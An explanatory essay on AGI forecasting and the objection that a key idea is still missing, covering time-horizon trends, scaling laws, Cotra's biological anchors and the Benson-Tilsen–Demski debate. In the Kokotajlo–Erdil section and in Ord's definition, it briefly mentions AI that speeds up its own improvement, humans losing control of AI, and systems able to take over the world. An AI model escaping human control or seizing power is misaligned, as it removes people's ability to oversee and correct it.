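# How AI forecasters handle the claim that a key idea is still missing

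## The objection and the forecasts it is aimed at

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do almost all the cognitive work people can do. Most forecasts of its arrival extend trends in the computing power used to train AI systems, the efficiency of the methods, or the systems' performance on tests. A long-standing objection holds that present methods lack something essential that nobody has found yet, so extending trends cannot show when AGI will arrive. Sceptics have proposed several candidates, including real reasoning, a model of how the world works, and learning on the job. Each is a proposed missing ingredient, meaning an undiscovered idea or mechanism that AI supposedly needs to reach a stated level of ability.

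### How a trend forecast works

A trend forecast needs a quantity that grows steadily, a threshold that the forecaster takes to mean AGI (or some milestone on the way), and some arithmetic to find the date at which they meet. For a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, the arithmetic is one line:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

One such quantity is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the time horizon on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the best models in September 2026 could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability, and the horizon was doubling about every four months. A working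 month is about 170 hours, just under six doublings from three hours. At that rate, six doublings take two years, so models would reach month-long tasks in 2028. 80,000 Hours gives the same year and expects multi-year tasks a year or two later.

The threshold is harder, because it is a judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used time horizons to predict when there will be an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the horizon required for this from three years to one because a new model had been so impressive (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If horizons double every four months, that change alone makes the predicted date about six months earlier. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded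 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. If none does, horizons can keep growing forever without reaching the threshold. This is the missing-ingredient objection, raised by trend forecasters about their own model.

Other forecasts start from inputs. The main one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For leading language models it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from a research group that measures AI progress. A scaling law ties this input to performance. It is a measured regularity linking a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute, and a common form is

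error = E + A ÷ Cᵃ

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of whatever error remains above the floor. For a language model, "error" means error at predicting text. How much of it has to go before the model can run a laboratory or a law practice is a further question, and the equation is silent on it.

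Developers also get more out of each operation through algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same result with less computing. Multiplying training compute by this gain gives effective compute. 80,000 Hours multiplies fourfold yearly growth in training compute by threefold yearly algorithmic progress to get a twelvefold yearly rise in effective compute. Forecasters usually base the amount needed for AGI on estimates about the brain. A forecaster who thought AGI needed a thousand times today's effective compute would expect it in a little under three years at this rate.

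The algorithmic figure is uncertain, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and that figure includes gains from better training data. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, closing the same thousandfold gap takes three years with twofold algorithmic gains and fifteen months with fiftyfold gains.

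All these trends come from one paradigm, the family of methods in use at a given time. Today, developers train a large neural network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. They let it reason at length before it answers, and they connect it to tools and a memory so it can carry out tasks with many steps.

Forecasters often run several extrapolations side by side. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) did this in November for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. The share of research tasks automated at the AI company Anthropic gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work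 gave mid-2028. Each extrapolation assumes that a recent trend continues all the way to the milestone, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same update also records a forecast that was too slow. From a METR report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is already making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given that less than a 4% chance.

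### The two arguments

Written out as premises, the case for a trend forecast runs:

1. The inputs to AI have grown at a steady rate, and they will keep growing over the years that the forecast covers.
2. As the inputs grew, ability on some measure rose in a regular way.
3. The same regularity will hold up to a stated threshold.
4. An AI at that threshold is AGI.
5. So AGI arrives at about the date when the trend reaches the threshold.

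The objection runs:

1. AGI needs ability X.
2. Present methods will not produce X at any scale developers can reach. X needs a new idea, Y.
3. Nobody knows Y.
4. Growth in inputs does not determine when somebody will find Y.
5. So growth in inputs does not give a date for AGI.

A sceptic can accept every past data point and still make this argument. Sceptics and forecasters disagree about whether the trend will continue to the threshold or, when the sceptics think the tests never measured X, about whether an AI at the threshold would really be AGI.

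The objection, if correct, shows only that the trend can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. AGI could still be close, since someone could find the missing idea next month. People often use the objection to argue that AGI is decades away, but that argument also needs evidence that ideas of this kind take a long time to find.

Trend forecasters mostly dispute the premise that growth in inputs leaves open when the missing idea will be found. 80,000 Hours argues that researchers can see when a method is running out, and will find another as long as computing power and talent keep growing. By its count, a new driver of progress has appeared every one or two years, and something more fundamental, like deep learning, about every ten. If that is right, the trend already includes the effect of such discoveries. But the ten-year rate is estimated from very few events. The argument also depends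 on inputs continuing to grow, and 80,000 Hours expects growth in computing and the research workforce to start running into limits around 2030, which would presumably slow the discovery of new ideas.

### Ideas that the trend depended on

The best available decomposition of AI progress suggests that some single ideas have mattered a lot, which is inconvenient for forecasters because one missing idea could then make a large difference. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training methods for language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more computing training then needed. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including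 the change of network design, raised it by a factor of about eight.

They then compared how whole designs behave as training compute grows. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, when both were given more compute. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimated that the full set of changes produced a gain of about 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, a later correction to how developers split compute between model size and data, contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two factors make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

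So a curve that seemed to show a steady supply of ideas may largely reflect one idea that helped more as budgets grew. Training compute, growing fourfold a year, takes about four years to increase by a factor of 352. On these numbers, a forecaster who said in 2016 that language models needed a better architecture would have been right in an important sense.

The result depends on extrapolating from LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷ FLOP to conclusions about 10²³ FLOP, which Epoch AI calls heroic. Epoch AI also suspects that better data explains much of the gain usually credited to algorithms, which these experiments did not test. The exact percentage could easily change, but it would take a much larger error to make the transformer unimportant.

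Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, are a newer example. The first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on its index, which combines many tests of ability, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. A forecast extrapolated only from the older kind of model would have predicted less than half the actual rate of improvement.

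### An argument that was always available

The objection is hard to accept in full because someone could have made it in the same words, and just as confidently, before every one of these advances. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the example of an object resting on a table. When someone pushes the table, the object moves with it. LeCun thought that no text explains this, so even "your GPT-5000" would never learn it. 80,000 Hours recounts that GPT-3.5 could answer the question with some consistency within a few months, and GPT-4 could answer it easily. In this case, the premise that present methods could not produce the ability was wrong.

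Reasoning, by contrast, really did lack an ingredient, which was found within a couple of years. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written so that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer them and others cannot. A sceptic had good reason to say then that something was missing. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning to chains of reasoning, and in 2024 the resulting model, o1, scored about 70%. A forecaster who had extrapolated from earlier progress would have done fairly well without knowing which method would produce the improvement.

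There is some reason to think this was more than luck. 80,000 Hours notes that training models to reason had not seemed to work before 2023, because each step was too unreliable for a long chain of reasoning to succeed. The method needed stronger base models, which came from more computing. Epoch AI similarly argues that the same training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019. In cases like this, growth in inputs affects when an idea becomes usable, even if it does not determine the exact month.

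It is less clear how much a missing idea could delay the forecast date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) passes on an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that the transformer could have been invented two years earlier, since many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. If a two-year delay is typical, which one case cannot show, a missing idea would widen a forecast's range of dates but the forecast would still be useful.

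Sceptics can also fairly reply that the list contains only abilities that AI has since gained. An ability that AI still lacks cannot appear among the refutations, so the record of sceptics being wrong about past abilities will look much the same whether or not they are right about the next one. The record does rule out treating the bare claim that something is missing as a reason to expect delay. To give such a reason, sceptics have to say which ability is missing and why present methods cannot reach it.

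### What is at stake: Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2026 Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their forecasts on Patel's podcast. The question was whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. (That is itself a move. The first chapter of an April 2025 interview that Erdil and a colleague gave to Patel has the title "AGI will take another 3 decades".)

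Erdil traced the disagreement to the software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI research on a roughly fixed stock of computing power, in a loop that runs for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Kokotajlo accepted that current systems have real gaps, such as needing far more data than people do to learn, but expected these to "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates.

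Neither position depends on present AI having everything it needs. Kokotajlo grants that something is missing and expects machines to supply it within a few years. Patel's view is similar. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster recalls arguing for a year and a half that these models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, while now expecting superintelligence by 2030.

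Patel reports that the two guests did not consider their probabilities hugely different, and that both think society needs a plan in either case. They still disagree about what to do now. Kokotajlo expects humans to lose control of AI unless its developers slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. A government planning for 2028 would make different choices from one planning for 2040 about almost everything that takes years to complete, including the research needed to control such systems.

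To take seriously the objection that a key idea is still missing, a forecaster must first state it precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. The forecaster must then find where it affects a forecast, whether that forecast is based on computing power or on measured abilities. Past cases and the sceptics' own record give some idea of how often such claims turn out to be right. The forecaster can then put a probability and a date on the missing idea, ask whether AI could do without it or find it unaided, and decide in advance which results would change the estimate.

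## Stating the claim so that it can be forecast

Nobody can put a probability on "AI lacks real understanding", because two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether it is true. A forecaster needs a claim more like "milestone M requires ability X, and by the end of 2030 no AI will do X to standard S unless somebody has found idea Y". Sceptics often don't specify all of these terms, and different choices for the missing ones can change a forecast by decades.

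### Filling in the blanks

Words like "reasoning" and "creativity" cover abilities that AI has gained at very different speeds, so a sceptic has to say which ability is out of reach. Even "long software projects" is too broad. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* separates software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check from all others, with a further category for those that also need no new ideas. AIs can often complete very large tasks that are easy to check, but this is weak evidence about the rest. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, lists the gap between such clean work and messy work, such as managing a real café, as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

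The milestone matters as much as the ability. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, complains that people use the same words to forecast very different things. His median of 2038 is for transformative AI, meaning systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. Lifland and colleagues forecast an Automated Coder, which only has to be worth more to an AI company than its human software engineers.

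If every AI that passes a hard milestone has also passed an easier one, then the harder one requires everything the easier one does. So the probability that X is necessary cannot fall as the milestone gets harder. A forecaster can consistently give a 10% chance that X is necessary for automating coding and an 80% chance that it is necessary for doing every job.

Many short-timeline forecasts need only the easier milestone and leave the rest to automated research. For example, a commenter on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, argues that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, so an AI that skilfully used the concepts already in books could improve itself without inventing any. The essay defines AGI as something that affects the world as humanity does, by working out how to work things out, and this definition is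 almost enough on its own to exclude such an AI.

An AI can also fail at a job even when no key idea is missing. Ord compares a superintelligence fresh from the data centre to a brilliant graduate, who would still start in an entry-level post. Reaching senior level might take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. A forecast of AI that does every job has to allow for that time separately.

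A sceptic can define the missing ingredient itself by what it does or by how it works. Continual learning, for example, could mean lasting improvement from experience after a system goes into use. Many jobs clearly need that, but good notes and a long enough memory might supply it without a new idea. It could also mean changing a network's internal weights while the network is in use. Anyone can check whether a system does this, but it is much less clear that any job requires it. It's easy to switch between these definitions mid-argument, but showing that the function is necessary and that the mechanism is absent doesn't establish that anything is missing.

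The claim also leaves unstated how many ideas are missing. Someone who says "we just need X" implies that AGI would follow soon after X. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debate this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), and Benson-Tilsen regards such claims as a recurring mistake. For example, a program that plays a game against a copy of itself is doing one kind of self-play, but the kind children do has far more structure, so a developer can have "self-play" and still lack most of what made it sound promising.

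Finally, a forecastable claim needs a test for whether the missing ingredient has arrived. Cole Wyeth, commenting on the same debate, offered an unusually usable one. Wyeth thought the clearest gap in language models was agency, citing a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business worse than a high-school student would. Wyeth would put at least 75% on short timelines if competent agency appeared. When another commenter asked what would show it, Wyeth named a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks, and had already offered to bet on it. The test is still ambiguous because Wyeth named no success rate, and a model's time horizon is longer at 50% reliability than at 80%.

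### Expensive or impossible

The largest ambiguity is in the word "requires". It might mean that AI could still reach the milestone without the missing idea, but would need k times as much computing as with it. Or it might mean that no amount of computing would be enough without the idea.

If the idea only saves computing, lacking it pushes the date back by

delay = log k ÷ log g

where g is the factor by which training compute grows each year. At the recent fivefold growth, a hundredfold penalty costs just under three years and a millionfold penalty about eight and a half. (That assumes the growth lasts, and a millionfold penalty runs well past 2030, when 80,000 Hours expects limits to bite.) The trend forecast survives with a later date.

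If the idea is a necessary condition, growth in computing stops mattering once there is enough of it, and everyone waits for the discovery. Let t(C) be the date when developers can afford the computing that suffices with the idea, t(kC) the date when they can afford enough to do without it, and t(Y) the date when somebody finds it. Then:

extra cost: arrival = the earlier of t(kC) and [the later of t(C) and t(Y)]

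necessary condition: arrival = the later of t(C) and t(Y)

As k grows without limit, the formula for extra cost becomes the formula for a necessary condition. A finite k has the same practical effect if nobody can afford it this century.

The transformer seems to have reduced the compute needed to reach a milestone, but not by a fixed factor k. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so k would have been larger for a harder milestone.

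Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues for both readings. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the strategy game StarCraft II, needed 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top league. A human professional needs at most 23 years, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard argues that nobody can supply the resources that such inefficient learning requires. Citing Ord's calculations, Bouchard writes that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already have would take five times the world's yearly electricity generation. But Bouchard also doubts that a further millionfold increase in data and computing would get a language model to its first correct and novel idea, which comes close to claiming that the missing idea is necessary. More efficient training would weaken the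 argument about electricity but not the argument about novel ideas.

Bouchard gives AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance before the end of 2032. Even if no amount of computing is enough, a figure that low requires near-certainty that nobody will find the missing ideas in seven years. Yet Bouchard says we have no idea when someone will solve one of the gaps, learning from video. Bouchard lists five obstacles, and giving each an independent one-in-four chance of being overcome in time would produce a figure of about 1 in 1,000, but the obstacles are not independent. A method that learned from much less data would ease the shortage of data, the electricity bill and the difficulty of adapting to change.

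A condition can also be necessary for a neural network but not for the system built around it. Demski grants that a transformer many times the size of a human brain would still fail to match nested parentheses beyond some depth, whereas a person can keep going with effort. Scaling can't remove that limit, but a model that can write and run a ten-line program can match parentheses for as long as the computer's memory lasts. A sceptic who says that transformers can never do X should therefore specify whether the transformer can use a computer.

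### Benson-Tilsen against Demski

When the debate began, Demski gave roughly a 50% to 60% chance of AI that rapidly improves itself to superintelligence by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen's figure was around 1%. (Both of them want AGI research to stop, so neither was defending the industry.)

Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search with very good feedback. Natural selection can favour a genetic change that subtly alters how a brain develops, even if the benefit appears only after twenty years of life. AI developers mostly get feedback on short tasks and small training runs, so Benson-Tilsen expects them to find the easiest ideas and end up with systems whose abilities are lopsided. Benson-Tilsen also argues that people know few of the ideas that evolution found, and that a large network doesn't contain them by default.

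Benson-Tilsen thinks that present systems most of all lack the ability to originate ideas, which is different from producing something new. A child works out largely on their own what a chair is and then learns the word, so the idea originates with the child even though billions of people had it before. A language model gets its idea of a chair by copying how people write about chairs. It can't copy the process of discovery because people rarely write that down. Mathematicians, for example, publish the proof and leave out the false starts.

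Benson-Tilsen then reconstructs the argument that people with short timelines seem to be making: AI keeps succeeding at new tasks, so although it may still do badly at truly novel ones, current research will soon fix that too. This induction depends on a premise that people rarely state. The premise might be that AI's successes have been getting steadily more creative and will continue to, that uncreative AI is enough to help human researchers invent creative AI, or that AI is already creative. A longer list of successes supports the first premise only if the later tasks took more creativity than the earlier ones. People can misjudge this. Fluent conversation in chatbots, for example, turned out to take less general intelligence than people had assumed. Demski was also surprised by this and agreed with something like this point.

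Demski first suggested that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, since the models learn from human writing, and Demski conceded the point. Demski's better reply was that developers had already got past that limit. A model that only imitates can do at best what people have demonstrated in large amounts of data. With ChatGPT, in November 2022, OpenAI added training on human feedback, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, even if they could not produce it. Reasoning models then raised it to whatever a computer can check. Companies had changed their methods when they needed to, so Demski expected them to do it again.

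Benson-Tilsen compared this to watching the number of horses on a carriage go from one to two to four to eight, and predicting a carriage that can tow a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but not by adding horses. The analogy shows that both he and Demski expect progress to continue and to require new ideas. They disagree about how big those ideas are. Benson-Tilsen is thinking of insights that most researchers never have, while Demski means ordinary work on an algorithm, where someone finds a few changes that together improve it by a factor of ten or a hundred.

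Demski's forecast depended much more on new ideas than on scaling. If training runs grew 568-fold by July 2030 and nothing else about AI changed, Demski would give superintelligence no more than a 10% chance. Most of the original 50% to 60% therefore came from changes of method that nobody had yet made. Demski expected about one such change every two years. If they arrive independently at that average rate, the chance of at least one in five years is 92%, of at least three 46%, and of at least five 11%. So someone could accept Demski's rate and still think AGI by 2030 unlikely, depending on how many more changes they think AI needs. The two changes that have already happened don't show how many remain. Ord has the same worry about benchmarks, where there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten.

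The last step of Benson-Tilsen's argument also has a gap. Benson-Tilsen says that without strong evidence that we already have most of the ideas, a forecaster should be fairly uninformed, and that an uninformed forecast is spread over a long period. But the chance of early arrival depends on how the forecast is spread. Spreading it evenly over the next hundred years puts 5% on the first five. An equally natural way to express ignorance about a waiting time is to spread the forecast evenly on a logarithmic scale from one year to a hundred, which puts 35% on arrival by year five. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't justify a figure as low as 1%. Benson-Tilsen must also claim that the missing ideas are of the once-in-a-lifetime kind, and supports this by appealing to the history of ideas in general, without counting cases.

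Demski objected that the same reasoning would make a bridge look far off even while engineers were building it. Benson-Tilsen replied, reasonably, that to predict a bridge within a few years you would want to have seen its core parts work. By the end, Demski had reworked the steps and lowered the estimate to about 30%. That outcome would require either that one or two more changes of method be enough to produce AI research assistants capable of major innovation, or that scaling produce them before the money ran out around 2028.

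### Whack-a-mole

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live round of the debate, raised an objection that does not depend on any particular flaw. A sceptic names something that language models can't do, an optimist suggests a fix, and the sceptic names something else. After enough rounds of this, Bagiński argued, the optimist should expect more flaws that nobody has named yet. The pattern is familiar from arguments about AI safety, in which a researcher patches each danger as it appears, only for another to take its place.

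Demski thought the comparison failed, because in safety the first problem that researchers miss could kill everyone. Capabilities researchers can fail and try again, so they are playing whack-a-mole "with infinite retries". They also need to fix only the flaws that stop AI from speeding up its own development.

Bagiński answered in the comments that the flaws may have a common source. If so, fixing them one at a time might never address it, or might not do so by 2030, the date in dispute. That seems right, because unlimited retries are a reason to expect researchers to succeed eventually, but Demski was defending a specific date. Demski's best response was that each fix yields a stronger AI to help with the next, and that a pattern in the fixes might reveal the source. Bagiński found this somewhat persuasive but still thought it rather unlikely to work.

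Retries are also limited in practice. They take little time or money when a computer can check an answer in seconds, which is why reasoning models improved so much at mathematics and code. As Ord points out, an AI that learned to run a café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Demski's reply is therefore strong when a quick test can reveal the flaw, but weak when revealing it takes a year of real business.

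A forecaster can look for signs that models' flaws share a source. If the flaws are separate, fixing many of them should leave fewer, and models should do better on their first attempt at kinds of test that nobody trained them for. If the flaws share a source, scores on each old test will rise, but first attempts at new kinds of test will stay about as bad as before.

### Which examples of failure still hold

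Much of the 2025 argument rested on things language models could not do at the time. One of Demski's examples was proving a new theorem. A model would write a plausible proof that contained a basic error, usually assuming what it was meant to prove. Newer models still made such errors, but they were harder to find.

That example no longer holds. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks (quoted in Willison 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so an error of the kind Demski described would have been caught. Demski had suspected that such errors came from training models to satisfy the user, and that better training would remove them. The results fit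 that explanation better than a basic inability to go beyond known cases, although an outside checker would also help a model that still made such errors.

Demski had also found that models could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook, but made basic mistakes when a question departed slightly from it. Demski had not tried this with reasoning models. The finding is plainly out of date as a general limit on AI mathematics, but it may have held up better as a description of thinking alongside a model. In *LLMs in math 2026* (2026), a mathematician reports getting much of the benefit of LLMs from faster coding and literature searches, but still names personal understanding as the main bottleneck.

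Bouchard asked in November 2025 why language models, after trillions of words of output, had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field. Claude solved Knuth's problem about four months later. An AI disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, went further, without a millionfold increase in computing. By Ord's account, it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related.

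Benson-Tilsen had set a different test, predicting that in the next few years language models probably would not come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as the ones people invent. The test did not include proving theorems. Benson-Tilsen also predicted that the models would not do insightful science on their own, or match existing models' performance using 300 times less training data (Benson-Tilsen later thought the figure should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000).

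The prediction about concepts had not been proven wrong by the summer of 2026. Ord said in July that AI had not shown it could create a new theory the way Claude Shannon created information theory. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics, according to *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Demski worries that people keep redefining creativity as whatever AI cannot yet do. They often do, but Benson-Tilsen wrote this test down before the results came in.

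The autumn's proofs could change the answer, though it is hard to look for new concepts in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. If the proof contains concepts that mathematicians would value, nobody has yet extracted them. October's proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is more promising because human experts have already unpacked it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). If mathematicians start building their own theories on concepts they found in it, that will count heavily against Benson-Tilsen's prediction.

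## Where the claim enters a forecast based on computing power

Decades before anyone trained a large language model, forecasters were using computing power to predict when AGI would arrive. They based their compute anchor, an estimate of how much computing AGI requires, on the brain. In the book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated that a whole brain does about 10 trillion operations a second. He then extended the trend in computer hardware and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, so he expected human-level AI at about the same time.

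Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as dialogues with past forecasters, that supercomputers were fast enough by 2008. The hardware was on schedule, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. In 1999, Moravec had already moved his date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same method and each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 2,000 times Moravec's, and he expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023.

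These forecasts were based only on hardware and had no term for knowing how to build a mind. Moravec assumed that engineers with enough computing power would work out how to use it, but by 2008 they had not done so. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. An engineer today would train one larger model instead, but at the time wider neural networks helped little and deeper ones did not work. Researchers lacked a general way to turn more computing into better results, so a key idea really was missing.

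### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, was a much more careful attempt. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec had counted the computing a brain uses from moment to moment, whereas Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train a model with that kind of ability, and when a developer could afford it.

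Nobody knows the first number, so Cotra worked out six estimates from biology and gave each a probability. The medians below come from Epoch AI's guide to the report, and the probabilities are Cotra's.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of computing | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
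| Short horizon | A brain-scale network that gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A model as fast as a brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-scale network that needs up to 12 days for useful feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-scale network that needs up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
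| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

Two of the estimates are simple multiplications. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and 32 years is about a billion seconds, so a lifetime comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. She raised this a thousandfold, mainly because neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor had a brain about the size of a nematode worm's and that about 10²¹ of these ancestors were alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, which comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

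The three horizon anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, use a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computing the model does to handle one second's worth of human experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. N is the number of training examples, which grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience the model must go through before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but a model learning to master a new profession might need years of experience for each example. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and the required computing is proportional to it.

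Cotra also ruled out training requirements below the level of AlphaStar, the StarCraft system, which took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. If that much computing had been enough for transformative AI, some company would presumably have built it already. She discounted amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP for the same reason. Together, these changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

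The second half of the calculation concerns what developers can afford. As Epoch AI summarises it, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that the amount of computing needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

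### Where a missing idea goes in the calculation

This calculation treats much of what a sceptic would call missing as a need for more computing power. Cotra accepted that the models of 2020 had not clearly shown that they could learn new skills quickly, which seems important for transformative work, but she thought they might just be too small. If this ability is hard to train because its benefits showed up in natural selection only over whole lifetimes, H is measured in years and the estimate rises to about 10³⁷ FLOP. The missing ability then delays AI until the extra computing becomes affordable.

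The anchors that require less computing depend on somebody having a good idea soon. Cotra's requirements are for "2020 architectures and algorithms", meaning what researchers could build with the knowledge of 2020 and two to five years of trying. Taken literally, the genome anchor would require a design with less than a millionth of the usual number of parameters for the computing it uses. Cotra doubted that researchers could find one without either learning how the genome builds a brain or inventing something equally good. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so if this anchor were right, training a model about a tenth the size of a mouse brain to learn new video games quickly should have cost only around $2 million. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed, which gave her some evidence for her doubt.

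*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) quotes Cotra dividing algorithmic progress into two kinds. The first is steady improvement from repeated work on existing methods, and the second is a breakthrough that takes the difficulty of training a transformative model from "impossible" or "astronomically large" to "broadly feasible". The halving every two to three years represents only the steady kind. A breakthrough matters most in the final row of the table, which covers the case where even as much computing as evolution used would not be enough with the methods of 2020. Cotra assumed that in this case no transformative AI would arrive this century.

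Cotra's forecast represents the claim that AI needs some undiscovered idea as a 10% chance of "not before 2100". She gave several reasons for keeping this probability so low. Neural networks had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computing than evolution used on those abilities. AlphaStar's entire training used computing equivalent to less than a second of evolutionary history. Engineers could also run a better search than evolution did, with smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness. And 10⁴¹ FLOP was so far beyond any existing training run that few experts had considered what that much computing could do. She thought 25% would be defensible but did not see how anyone would defend 50%.

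Sceptics would put the probability that the methods of 2020 could never be enough above 10%. Raising it to 25%, and shrinking the other probabilities in proportion, lowers the chance of transformative AI before 2050 from 47% to 39%. Raising it to 50% lowers that chance to 26%, which is still high enough to take seriously, even with no allowance for someone finding the missing idea in time.

That last assumption is much too gloomy as a general rule. A more complete version, with q as the probability that an undiscovered idea is necessary, would be:

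P(AI by year t) = (1 − q) × P(enough computing by t) + q × P(enough computing and the idea by t)

Cotra set the second term to zero for every year up to 2100. With q at 10%, this could lower the probability for any year by at most ten percentage points, so the simplification did little harm. For a forecaster who puts q at 50%, most of the disagreement about dates concerns the term that Cotra left out.

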